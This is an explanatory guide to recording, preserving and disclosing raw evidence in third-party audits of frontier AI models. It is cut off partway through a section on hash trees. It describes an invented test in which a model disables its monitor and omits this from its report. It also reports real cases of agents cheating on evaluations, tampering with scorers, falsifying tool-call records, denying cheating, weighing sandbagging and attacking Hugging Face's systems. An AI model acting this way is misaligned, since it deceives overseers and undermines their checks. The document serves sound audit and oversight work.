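# Keeping and disclosing raw evidence in third-party audits of AI models

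## What counts as raw evidence and who relies on it

A third-party audit of a frontier AI model is an examination of the model, or of the company that built it (the developer), by an outside person or organization (the auditor). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The auditor's report contains findings, such as "the model disabled its monitor in 4% of runs". The raw evidence is the large set of records behind each finding: the instructions the model received, the text it wrote, the commands it ran and the marks a grader gave it. Readers have to take the auditor's word for a finding unless they can see this evidence or know of someone trustworthy who has.

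Third-party audits of AI models are recent and mostly voluntary. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators told NPR that there is no common standard for what their reports include. They can also have little time to read records. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

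Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside process that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a review of one system over some weeks, in which the auditor takes much of what the developer states on trust. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to catch a developer that is actively deceiving the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

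Auditing in their full sense did not yet exist when they wrote, but they counted one review among the first at AAL-1. In that review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, checked Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. People also use "audit" more loosely for several jobs that leave different records.

### Testing, checking and investigating

The most familiar audit job is testing a model, in which the auditor gives the model tasks and observes what it does. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The harness is the software that gives the model the task and tools and collects the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of this testing as providing additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. An auditor who operates the harness also makes most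 of the records. But most outside testers get only the access that ordinary users have, as Brundage and colleagues found, so they can't get records of what happens on the developer's side of the interface.

An auditor checking a developer's claims and practices starts from something the developer has already asserted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of how its member companies use outsiders, describes several ways to do this. Assessors can re-run the developer's own tests, examine whether those tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or follow the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. An auditor may also examine the company itself by reading decision logs, meeting notes and internal risk assessments and by interviewing staff. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically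 assessing a whole company is a more promising way to judge the risk of misaligned models than assessing one model at its release. In all this work, the developer made most of the records for its own purposes before the audit began.

Incident investigators work backwards from something that went wrong, as staff of METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants for such work: complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of training data to see how often similar things happened there. Nobody designed those records for investigators, and some may have seemed worthless before the incident.

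A single audit can include all of these kinds of evidence. The practical difference between them is who made the records, because whoever made them could have lost or omitted some.

### From record to finding

Raw evidence means the original records that the auditor used to reach a finding and that someone else would need to reconstruct it. This excludes cleaned-up extracts in a report's appendix, which are not original, and the auditor's emails about meeting times, which are not needed to reconstruct a finding.

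In an invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a model will sabotage the oversight of its own work. The auditor gives the model a slow nightly data job on a test server and asks it to make the job faster. A monitoring program on the server records every command, and the auditor tells the model not to touch that program. The auditor runs this test 1,000 times. After each run, a judge model (an AI model that scores another model's work) receives the record of the run with a short rubric (the marking instructions) and marks the run "sabotage" or "clean". It marks 40 runs "sabotage", and the auditor reports a rate of 4.0%.

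| Layer | In the sabotage test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | 1,000 transcripts, the logs of the harness and server, the settings, the judge model's inputs and replies | The runs and the grading themselves |
| Score | "Sabotage" or "clean" for each run | The judge model, applying the auditor's rubric |
| Summary | 40 of 1,000, or 4.0% | Arithmetic on the scores |
| Finding | "The model disabled its monitor in 4% of runs" | The auditor's reading of the summary |

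A reviewer can derive the lower rows of this table from the higher ones, but not the reverse. For example, a reviewer with the list of scores can recompute the 4.0%, but one with only the 4.0% can't tell which 40 runs it refers to. Similarly, a reviewer with only the list of scores can't tell whether run 212 was scored correctly.

The meanings of "log" and "transcript" vary. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart, METR and elsewhere, calls any record that arises from using an AI system a log. Narrower definitions are more useful to auditors. A transcript is the ordered record of one run's instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. A log is a record that software writes automatically, and it can include events missing from the transcript,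 such as file operations and network requests.

Each score is a judgement derived from a transcript, so it cannot replace the transcript. But the record of how the judge model reached the score is raw evidence too, since the figure of 40 cannot be rebuilt without it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that grading is itself a source of variation and conclude that the log should include the grader's input, rubric and decision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, gives outside evaluators the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that summary statistics are insufficient on their own and that evaluators should keep full logs of both the model at work and the judge.

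### How a transcript can overturn a score

Here is run 212 of the invented test, cut down to its main events.

1. The instructions ask the model to get the nightly job under ten minutes and forbid it to touch the monitor.
2. The model lists the programs running on the server. The monitor is using a third of the processor.
3. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, the model notes that the job would fit if the monitor were off.
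4. The model issues a command to stop the monitor, and the server confirms that the monitor has stopped.
5. The job finishes in eight minutes. The model's closing message reports the improvement and leaves out the monitor.

The judge model marks the run "sabotage", and a human reader would agree. In another version of step 4, the model only restarts the job, but the server runs out of memory and the operating system shuts the monitor down. The monitor has still stopped by the end, and the judge model, without checking closely, gives the same mark. This time the mark is wrong, and the entry that proves it may appear only in the server's log, not in the transcript.

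Alternatively, suppose step 4 stays the same, but in step 1 a fault in the harness drops the line about the monitor. The model did stop the monitor, so the score is right about the act, but "sabotage" is a poor name for it because nobody had forbidden it.

A rubric based only on whether the monitor stopped can also err in the model's favor. If the model tries to stop the monitor but the server rejects the command for lack of permission, the monitor keeps running and the run counts as clean. A run also counts as clean if the model declines the whole job at step 2, though it provides no evidence of how the model behaves when it does the work.

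These distinctions change the rate. If 15 of the 40 marks came from memory failures, the rate drops from 4.0% to 2.5%. If 30 runs counted as clean also contained attempts that failed for lack of permission, the rate of attempts becomes 55 in 1,000, or 5.5%. If instead all 40 marks are correct but the model declined the job in 200 other runs, excluding those runs gives a rate of 40 in 800, or 5.0%.

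Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from real tests in which agents (models that act through tools over many steps) found the answers to security puzzles on blogs or changed the evaluation code to report success. Errors in the tests can also make scores too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Kirgis and colleagues reviewed records from a customer-service test called τ-Bench Airline, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate by nearly 50% how often the best agents succeed in all five of five attempts.

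Dubois and colleagues describe a case similar to the declined job. They ran 40 security challenges ten times each, found the scores unexpectedly low and began reading the transcripts. In several, the model had refused key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed others because the models refused in varied language, so finding the others depended on having kept the transcripts.

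The volume of transcripts makes them difficult to review by hand. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, and many of the transcripts the institute generates run to the equivalent of dozens of pages. Auditors therefore use scanners, which are programs or AI models that search transcripts for particular behaviour. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scanner-assisted review found verified flaws in widely used tests, but that accuracy varied with the test, the kind of flaw and the judge model. It recommends using scanners to supplement human review. Someone has to be able to check a scanner's verdict, like any other score, against the transcript.

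Kirgis and colleagues think transcripts would still need to be read even if tests were better designed, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some things leave no trace in the outcome. They cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered in its chain of thought whether to underperform on a capability test, then answered honestly. A model that never wrote anything of the kind would have earned the same score, so better answer-checking would not reveal the difference. Transcripts can show what a model wrote and did, but not everything that went into it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

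### Who needs the records, and for what

The auditor needs the raw evidence first, to reach the finding and later to defend it. Anyone who reviews the auditor's work then needs it too, whether that is a second auditor, a regulator, the developer or an independent researcher. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should document their procedures, evidence, criteria and the reasoning behind key judgements well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the approach and verify the results. They allow an exception for techniques unique to the auditor. This exception is sizeable, because a private test is often what a reviewer would most like to examine.

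The developer wants to know what to fix and to get a fair hearing. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it set opportunities to correct factual errors in draft findings. To dispute a finding about a particular run, the developer has to see the transcript of that run. But Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, since a model that has trained on a test may pass it without being any safer. The transcript contains the test, so the auditor has good reason to withhold the document the developer needs to dispute the finding.

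A regulator has to decide whether the developer followed the law or kept its own commitments. It will seldom want to read 1,000 transcripts, but it may need the power to ask for them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving regulators the full report in some cases and the public a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the developer writes the summary, the auditor would attest that it is fair. The public thus relies on records it will never see, and is protected because someone competent and independent could check them.

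Developers' own proposals for disclosure do not extend to the raw records. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These descriptions are useful, but a reader who had all of them could not tell whether a particular run was sabotage.

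### Recording, preserving, disclosing and explaining gaps

People who argue about audit evidence often confuse four separate duties. Recording means capturing events during the test. If the harness didn't save the chain of thought, nobody can recover it later. Preserving means keeping the records intact for as long as someone may need to check them. Disclosing means letting a particular person see particular records. Explaining means stating what is missing and why. The law imposes some of these duties, but many rest only on contract or professional habit.

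Preserving raw evidence and disclosing it are separate requirements, and an auditor can meet one without the other. Suppose an auditor tests a model for sabotage, publishes the 40 transcripts marked "sabotage" and deletes the other 960. A reviewer can no longer check the deleted transcripts for failed sabotage attempts. An auditor may be right to keep every transcript and show none to outsiders if they contain dangerous material. Confidentiality can be a reason to withhold transcripts, but never to delete them or to avoid saying whether they still exist.

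Explaining takes the least effort of the four and is the easiest to forget. Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to list exclusions with the reason for each, including denial of access. SecureBio's note about its four days explains a limit on time, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement about what OpenAI had redacted. An explanation does not replace the record, though. If a disk failure destroys 300 of the 1,000 transcripts, including 12 of the 40, an auditor who admits it tells readers how far to discount the finding, but nobody can check those 12 runs.

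## Recording a test run so that others can check it

The clearest official guidance on what auditors should record comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued its best practice for automated tests in July 2026. The network asks outside evaluators to keep full logs of the model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Without these details, it may be impossible to interpret the logs later.

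The guidance covers measuring what models can do. It formally excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the hypothetical sabotage test is both. But the Network adds that many of the guidance's practices also suit agents. The case for full logs is stronger for agents, since an agent may take hundreds of steps between the instructions and the result.

The Network built on a draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft, NIST AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for choosing and running automated tests, and for analysing and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. Two later NIST drafts are broader in scope. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*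 (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers what organisations publish about their AI, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment.

### What to save from each run

For the sabotage test, a complete record of one run would contain these items.

| Item | Question it lets a reviewer answer |
|---|---|
| Every instruction and other input, word for word | Did the model know that the monitor was off limits? |
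| Every output, including unfinished ones | Did the model admit to stopping the monitor? |
| Chain of thought, where available | Did the model write that it meant to stop the monitor? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the server carry out the command or reject it? |
| Timestamps | Did the monitor stop before or after the command? |
| Exact model version and provider | Which model does the 4% describe? |
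| Sampling and reasoning settings, token limit | Did the model have room to do the job honestly? |
| Safeguards on or off | Does the 4% apply to the product the public uses? |
| Harness version and code commit | Could a known bug explain the result? |
| Network policy | Could the model have looked up the test online? |
| Task version | Did the model get the same job in all 1,000 runs? |
| Scorer code | How did the marks turn into 4.0%? |
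| Judge model, its prompt and its replies | Why did this run count as sabotage? |
| Errors and restarts | Did the model stop the monitor, or did a crash? |

A model's input comes partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The auditor should therefore save the text that the model received at each step, as well as the template that the harness filled in. If a fault dropped the line about the monitor before it reached the model, the template would still contain that line.

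Tool results are inputs too, since the model reads them. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it, which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that researchers noticed this only later. A record of only the model's outputs would not have included these error messages.

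*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a record that lets others retrace how an agent got its score. For each tool call, the record includes the command or request, the files or web addresses involved, the time if available, and a pointer to the raw log. For each file the agent produces, it includes the location and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). It also includes the task's rules, because the same action can be fair in one test and cheating in another. For example, an agent that repairs software has to read the project's files, but if one of them contains the correct repair, reading it changes what the test measures.

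Timestamps matter most when two machines keep separate logs. If the server ran out of memory during run 212, a reviewer has to line up the harness's transcript with the server's log to see what happened first. This works only if the two clocks agreed or the auditor recorded the difference between them.

The model's name doesn't fully identify what the auditor tested. The International Network points out that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because they limit how much text it can take in or store its numbers less precisely to save memory. Test settings can matter as much. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) up to 50 million. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its token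 limit. The Network also wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why, and how the evaluators tried to get round them.

An auditor who allows internet access needs to record which sites the model could reach and which it visited, because agents sometimes look up the answers. When Scale AI, another outside evaluator, blocked its models from Hugging Face, which hosts many tests, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *Background* to CAISI's work on cheating in tests. Without a record of the network policy, a reviewer who repeated such a test with the site blocked could mistake the drop for a change in the model.

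Faults in the software can also change results. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard setup lacked. So an auditor should save the versions of all installed packages along with the commit, which identifies the exact version of the code. Bugs can also affect the logs themselves. In late 2026 UK AISI fixed a bug in its test software, Inspect, that had made some cut-off logs appear empty without raising an error. A reviewer who finds an empty log needs the software version to know whether this bug could be the cause.

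The Network acknowledges that evaluators with little money may have to choose between items, but it doesn't say which should come first. A sensible rule is to start with whatever nobody can recreate. An auditor can rerun the scorer on a saved transcript and look up old code by its commit, but can't recover a lost transcript, server log or provider's reply.

### Saving the judge's work

For every verdict, the auditor should save the judge model's version and settings, its full prompt including the rubric, the material it received and its full reply. The judge may receive only part of a transcript, because harnesses sometimes split long ones. If it wrongly labels a memory failure as sabotage, for example, a reviewer could see from the saved material that it never received the server's log, which would explain the error.

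Dubois and colleagues describe refusals in their log-analysis guide. The models were attempting security challenges from a test called Cybench, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no time limit. To follow up, the researchers built a judge model that sorts transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. They used it to count refusals in 1,247 transcripts from four models, but ran into several problems with the judge. At first it sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they changed the prompt.

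They then compared the judge's labels with a researcher's own. The judge scored an F1 of 0.998 on whether a refusal had occurred. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect. The judge chose the right label out of four 99.0% of the time. While checking these results, they noticed that some models gave up by claiming a challenge was unsolvable, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. The same transcript could therefore get different labels before and after the change, so each verdict needs to be recorded with the version of the rubric used to reach it.

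Even this careful paper leaves it unclear which model served as the judge and how many samples were used to validate it. It names GPT-5 as the model being validated but attributes the F1 score to Claude Sonnet 4. It also describes the validation set as both 400 samples and 25% of the dataset, though a quarter of the dataset's 1,247 samples is about 312. These are probably writing errors that could be resolved quickly by checking the judge's logs.

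### Scores that changed after people read the transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues give the most complete account of correcting a published test, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent helps simulated customers change or cancel bookings while following a written policy. The researchers collected results from 13 models and looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, since either pattern suggests a wrong answer key. They had two judge models compare the transcripts with the policy and the official answers, and then checked each task by hand.

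Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a grader that rejected correct actions because data types did not match. After Kirgis and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that the 13 models completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

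The judge models could not have done this alone. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but the human reviewers judged about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's to be wrong. Amazon researchers had earlier reviewed the 50 tasks by hand, and their verdicts matched those of the human reviewers on only 41. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict on every task, so a reader who disputes a few of them can work out a different figure.

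The method is biased, though, because the judges' rubric covered only failed runs. It could reveal undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. Similarly, an auditor who rereads only the 40 runs marked "sabotage" can lower the reported rate but not raise it.

The same transcripts also showed how often the models gave in to pressure from customers, which the original score did not measure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

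Saved transcripts can also show that a score was too high. CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known security flaws, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success due to cheating, because the agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw. On Cybench the figure was at least 0.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it was at least 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and at least 0.2% for disabling the checks. CAISI could calculate these figures only because it had kept the transcripts.

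Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for a record of the run. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The institute says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results to make sure cheating has not inflated the results.

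### Discarded, failed and debugging runs

An auditor rarely uses every run, because servers crash, providers return errors, and the first attempts at a new test often contain mistakes. Excluding these runs from a calculation may be reasonable, but a reviewer needs to see them to judge whether it was.

Suppose the server restarted during 200 of the 1,000 sabotage runs, including 30 of the 40 marked "sabotage". The auditor decides that the restarts spoiled these runs and drops all 200. The sabotage rate falls from 4.0% to 10 in 800, or 1.25%. If the restarts themselves stopped the monitor, the 30 marks were wrong and the auditor was right to drop the runs. But the restarts may have delayed the model, which then stopped the monitor to make up the lost time. In that case the auditor has thrown away the best evidence of when the model commits sabotage, since it did so in 15% of those runs.

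A reviewer with the 200 transcripts and the server's logs can find out which explanation is correct. A reviewer who knows only that the auditor excluded 200 runs can work out only that the rate across all 1,000 is between 1.0%, if none of the 200 was sabotage, and 21.0%, if all of them were. A reviewer who doesn't know about the exclusion has no reason to doubt the 1.25%.

Automatic restarts can have the same effect without anyone deciding to drop a run. Many harnesses retry a run that ends in an error. If stopping the monitor sometimes crashes the server, a harness that keeps only the successful retry will discard runs that the auditor is looking for. Every attempt therefore needs its own record, with any error that ended it and a link to any attempt that replaced it.

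Whole tests that went wrong can also be worth keeping. UK AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it was impossible to solve. The scores were useless, but in what the institute calls a stand-out case, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, and set off a security alert.

Debugging runs show how the auditor arrived at the final version of the test. Suppose an auditor tries ten wordings of the instructions, running each 100 times, and the true rate of sabotage is 4% for every wording. By chance, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 7% and the lowest about 1%. An auditor who reports only the highest or only the lowest can therefore make the model look dangerous or safe without falsifying any records.

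The International Network tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also recommends splitting the test questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that evaluators don't look at until the final run. With labelled logs, a reviewer can check that the final questions did not appear in earlier runs. Auditors can also protect themselves by writing down their rules for excluding runs before they see any results.

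An auditor can still analyse a filtered selection of runs, provided the original archive is left unchanged. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs before their analysis by copying the complete ones from a larger archive into a new database.

### How Inspect records a test

Inspect, UK AISI's free software for testing AI models, automatically writes a log of each test, even if the test fails. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists what the log contains. These are the main top-level fields.

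| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `version` | Version of the log format |
| `status` | Whether the test has only started, succeeded, ended in an error or ended when someone cancelled it |
| `eval` | Task and its version, dataset, model, settings, limits, scorers, package versions and code commit |
| `plan` | Steps the harness took the model through |
| `results` | Number of planned and completed runs, and the overall scores |
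| `stats` | Start and end times and token use |
| `error` | The error that halted the test, if any |
| `invalidated` | Whether anyone has marked runs as invalid |
| `config_updates` | Settings that someone changed during the test |
| `tags`, `metadata` | Labels, such as "debugging" |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to the labels, with author and reason |
| `samples` | The individual runs |
| `reductions` | Scores combined across repeated runs |

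In Inspect, one test question is a sample and each repetition of it is an epoch, so run 212 of the sabotage test would be epoch 212 of a single sample. The entry for a run begins with its `input`, its `target` (the expected answer) and any `files` or `setup` script that prepared the server. `messages` contains the conversation, `output` contains the model's output, `events` contains a detailed sequence of what happened, and `scores` contains the marks. The entry also records the start and end times, any `error` or `limit` that stopped the run, and `error_retries`, which lists earlier errors that led to another attempt. `model_fallbacks` records whether a different model replaced the one under test.

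This covers most of what a reviewer needs, but the standard settings leave gaps. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves raw model requests and replies only for the first few calls and for errors, unless the auditor switches on full recording. The code commit comes with a marker called `dirty`, which is true if someone had changed the code without saving the changes as a new version. In that case the commit doesn't identify the code that ran, and the auditor has to save the code separately. Inspect also records only what passes through it, so the auditor would have to copy the server's own log to keep the evidence of the memory failure.

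Inspect may also give a test a `status` of "success" even though a crash interrupted some of its runs. This can happen when an auditor recovers the log and treats those runs as deliberately ended. If the auditor instead retries the failed test, Inspect leaves the old log unchanged and creates a new one that reuses the finished runs, so a reviewer should ask for both logs.

Auditors can also change a log after the test. When they correct a score, Inspect keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands that exclude runs of a finished test from its results or score them as empty attempts. These commands are useful for fixing real mistakes, but they could also change a result from 4.0% to 1.25%, so the auditor should save an untouched copy of the log before editing it.

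File size is seldom a good excuse for recording less. Logs can run to several gigabytes, but Inspect's standard format takes up about an eighth of the space of plain text. UK AISI says that changes to how repeated messages are stored have made typical agent logs about ten times smaller still.

### What an auditor cannot record

Some developers withhold a model's chain of thought or give outsiders only part of it. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. The developer may still have the missing text on its servers, and an auditor can ask for it. In other cases, the model never wrote the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. The auditor should therefore note whether the reasoning was complete, partial,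 withheld or never written, since a blank space could mean either of the last two.

An auditor who reaches the model over the internet cannot see what the provider is running. The log will contain the name and version that the provider reports, which may stay the same even if the provider changes its configuration halfway through the test or a bug degrades the model. The International Network suggests running a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores. Repeating those questions at the end would also help to reveal a change during the test, though a small one could still escape notice.

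An auditor can only partly record what a model does outside the auditor's own systems. When a model runs code on an outside service, for example, the auditor can save the commands the model sent and the replies it received, but the service's operator holds the logs of what happened on the service itself.

Finally, an auditor can record every setting and still be unable to repeat a run exactly. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. But the Network notes that outputs still vary at zero, for instance because of how providers process requests in batches. For an agent, one different word early on can lead to different actions later. Repeating the test can still check the overall rate. If the true rate of sabotage is 4%, a second set of 1,000 runs will produce between about 28 and 52 cases 95% of the time. A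 reviewer who gets 46 has good reason to believe the reported 4.0%, but still needs the original transcript to find out what happened in run 212.

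## Protecting the records from loss and tampering

The original transcript of run 212 can settle a dispute only if it still exists and nobody has changed it. Records get lost or altered in several ways, most of which involve no dishonesty.

Many storage systems delete old logs automatically, sometimes before anyone discovers a fault in the test. In 2026 Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests, identified one faulty test scenario as the source of incidents that its customers had disclosed. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past runs that summer and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. The commentary warns that a customer who asks whether its tests used a faulty setup may learn that the logs have been deleted, or that someone changed the setup without noting which runs used it. It recommends including an identifier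 for the stored evidence in the dated record of each run's setup.

Crashes and restarts destroy the most recent records. A harness that holds a transcript in memory until the run ends loses all of it if it crashes, and a server that restarts from a saved image may lose its latest logs. Most of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined after the Hugging Face attack were missing a little of the agents' activity, partly because of restarts.

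Staff can overwrite a transcript by accident while correcting a score, or delete an embarrassing one on purpose. A reviewer who has only the surviving files can't tell which happened. Selective copying is harder to notice because every copied file is genuine. If a script archives only the runs that ended normally, the archive will omit the crashed runs, but its transcripts will pass any test for alteration.

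The model under test can also interfere with the records. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications were all small in scale. Auditors therefore can't assume that an automatically generated log is accurate.

### Keeping records out of reach

The auditor should start by storing logs outside the system under test. In the sabotage test, the model can run commands on the server, so the server should send each log entry immediately to a second machine that the model can't log in to. Entries that have already been sent will survive if the server crashes or the model later tries to delete them. But a model that has taken over the server could make it send false entries from then on, so the harness and the network equipment should keep their own logs for a reviewer to compare with the server's.

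The auditor should restrict who can alter the stored records. Write-once storage accepts new files but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Analysts need only read access, and any correction should go into a new file. An administrator account can usually lift these restrictions. Whoever holds it should have no stake in the audit's result, and every use of the account should be logged in an entry that person can't erase.

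The auditor should also keep a second copy with another party. One mistaken command or unpaid bill can erase two copies held in the same cloud account. A copy held elsewhere would survive either one, and would protect readers if the auditor edited the original. If the transcripts are confidential, the auditor can encrypt the copy and leave the key with someone else.

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack shows the value of independent records. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, though the company did not yet know which model was behind them. Eleven days later, its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI had its own records of the agents, but Hugging Face did not have to rely on them to learn what had happened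 to its systems.

Hugging Face had not planned this copy. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents had launched the attack from a hijacked sandbox (an isolated machine for running code) at another company, and that Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. Hugging Face then matched the actions in them with its own platform's logs. This match is very important because the agents had administrator control of the sandbox and could have altered the logs there.

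The recovered log was incomplete, and it recorded the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which had their chains of thought, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Finally, the auditor should record every transfer. A chain of custody is a continuous record of who has held the evidence since its creation. Each entry gives the date and time, the sender, the recipient, the reason for the transfer, the number of files and a hash of the files. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 transcripts to a second auditor, who later reports having 988. If the entry includes the recipient's confirmation of 1,000, the loss happened after the transfer. If nobody counted the files, neither auditor can show whether the loss happened before or after the transfer. Courts have their own rules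 for evidence that a party has lost, but an auditor needs the chain of custody well before any lawsuit.

### Hashes and trusted timestamps

A hash lets a reviewer detect a change without comparing two whole files. The procedure takes three steps.

1. When a run ends, the auditor feeds the transcript into a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters.
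2. The auditor gives the hash to someone else or publishes it.
3. The reviewer later computes the hash of the transcript they have received and compares the two strings.

An auditor can check whether a transcript has been altered by computing its SHA-256 hash and comparing it with the hash recorded when the transcript was saved. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The recorded hash must be kept where a person who edits the transcript can't change it, because that person could recompute a hash stored beside the file.

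Publishing a hash doesn't reveal the text of a long transcript, but it can expose a short record. If the auditor hashed only the word "sabotage" or "clean" for each run, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. The auditor keeps the salt secret until a reviewer needs to check the record.

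A hash doesn't show when the record existed, so the auditor can send it to a timestamping authority, an outside service, while keeping the transcript private. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and time together with a secret key. A reviewer can then check the signature with the authority's public key. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the format for these timestamps. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses this kind of timestamp, together with hashes of the model's inputs and outputs, in a design for checking AI decisions on grant applications.

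A trusted timestamp proves that the record existed by the stated time, but not that it was new. An auditor who edits a transcript on Monday and gets a timestamp on Tuesday will have a valid timestamp for the edited version. Timestamping the record soon after a run ends leaves less time for anyone to tamper with it. The reviewer still has to trust the timestamping authority to keep an accurate clock and protect its signing key.

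For logs that grow during a test, the auditor can link the entries in a hash chain. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting or changing entry 50 breaks the link to entry 51. Someone could still cut off the end of the chain without breaking any link. Depositing the latest hash with an outside party every few minutes limits how much they could remove unnoticed.

### Sealing 1,000 transcripts with one hash

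A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many files into one. For the sabotage test, the auditor hashes each of the 1,000 transcripts and puts the hashes in order. The auditor then joins the hashes of runs 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for runs 3 and 4, and so on. This produces 500 hashes, and repeating the process gives 250, then 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. The final hash is called the root, and once it is published, any later change to the set can be detected.

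Suppose a reviewer receives the transcript of run 212 and wants to check whether it belongs to that set. The auditor supplies ten more hashes. The reviewer hashes the transcript and combines the result with each of the ten in turn.

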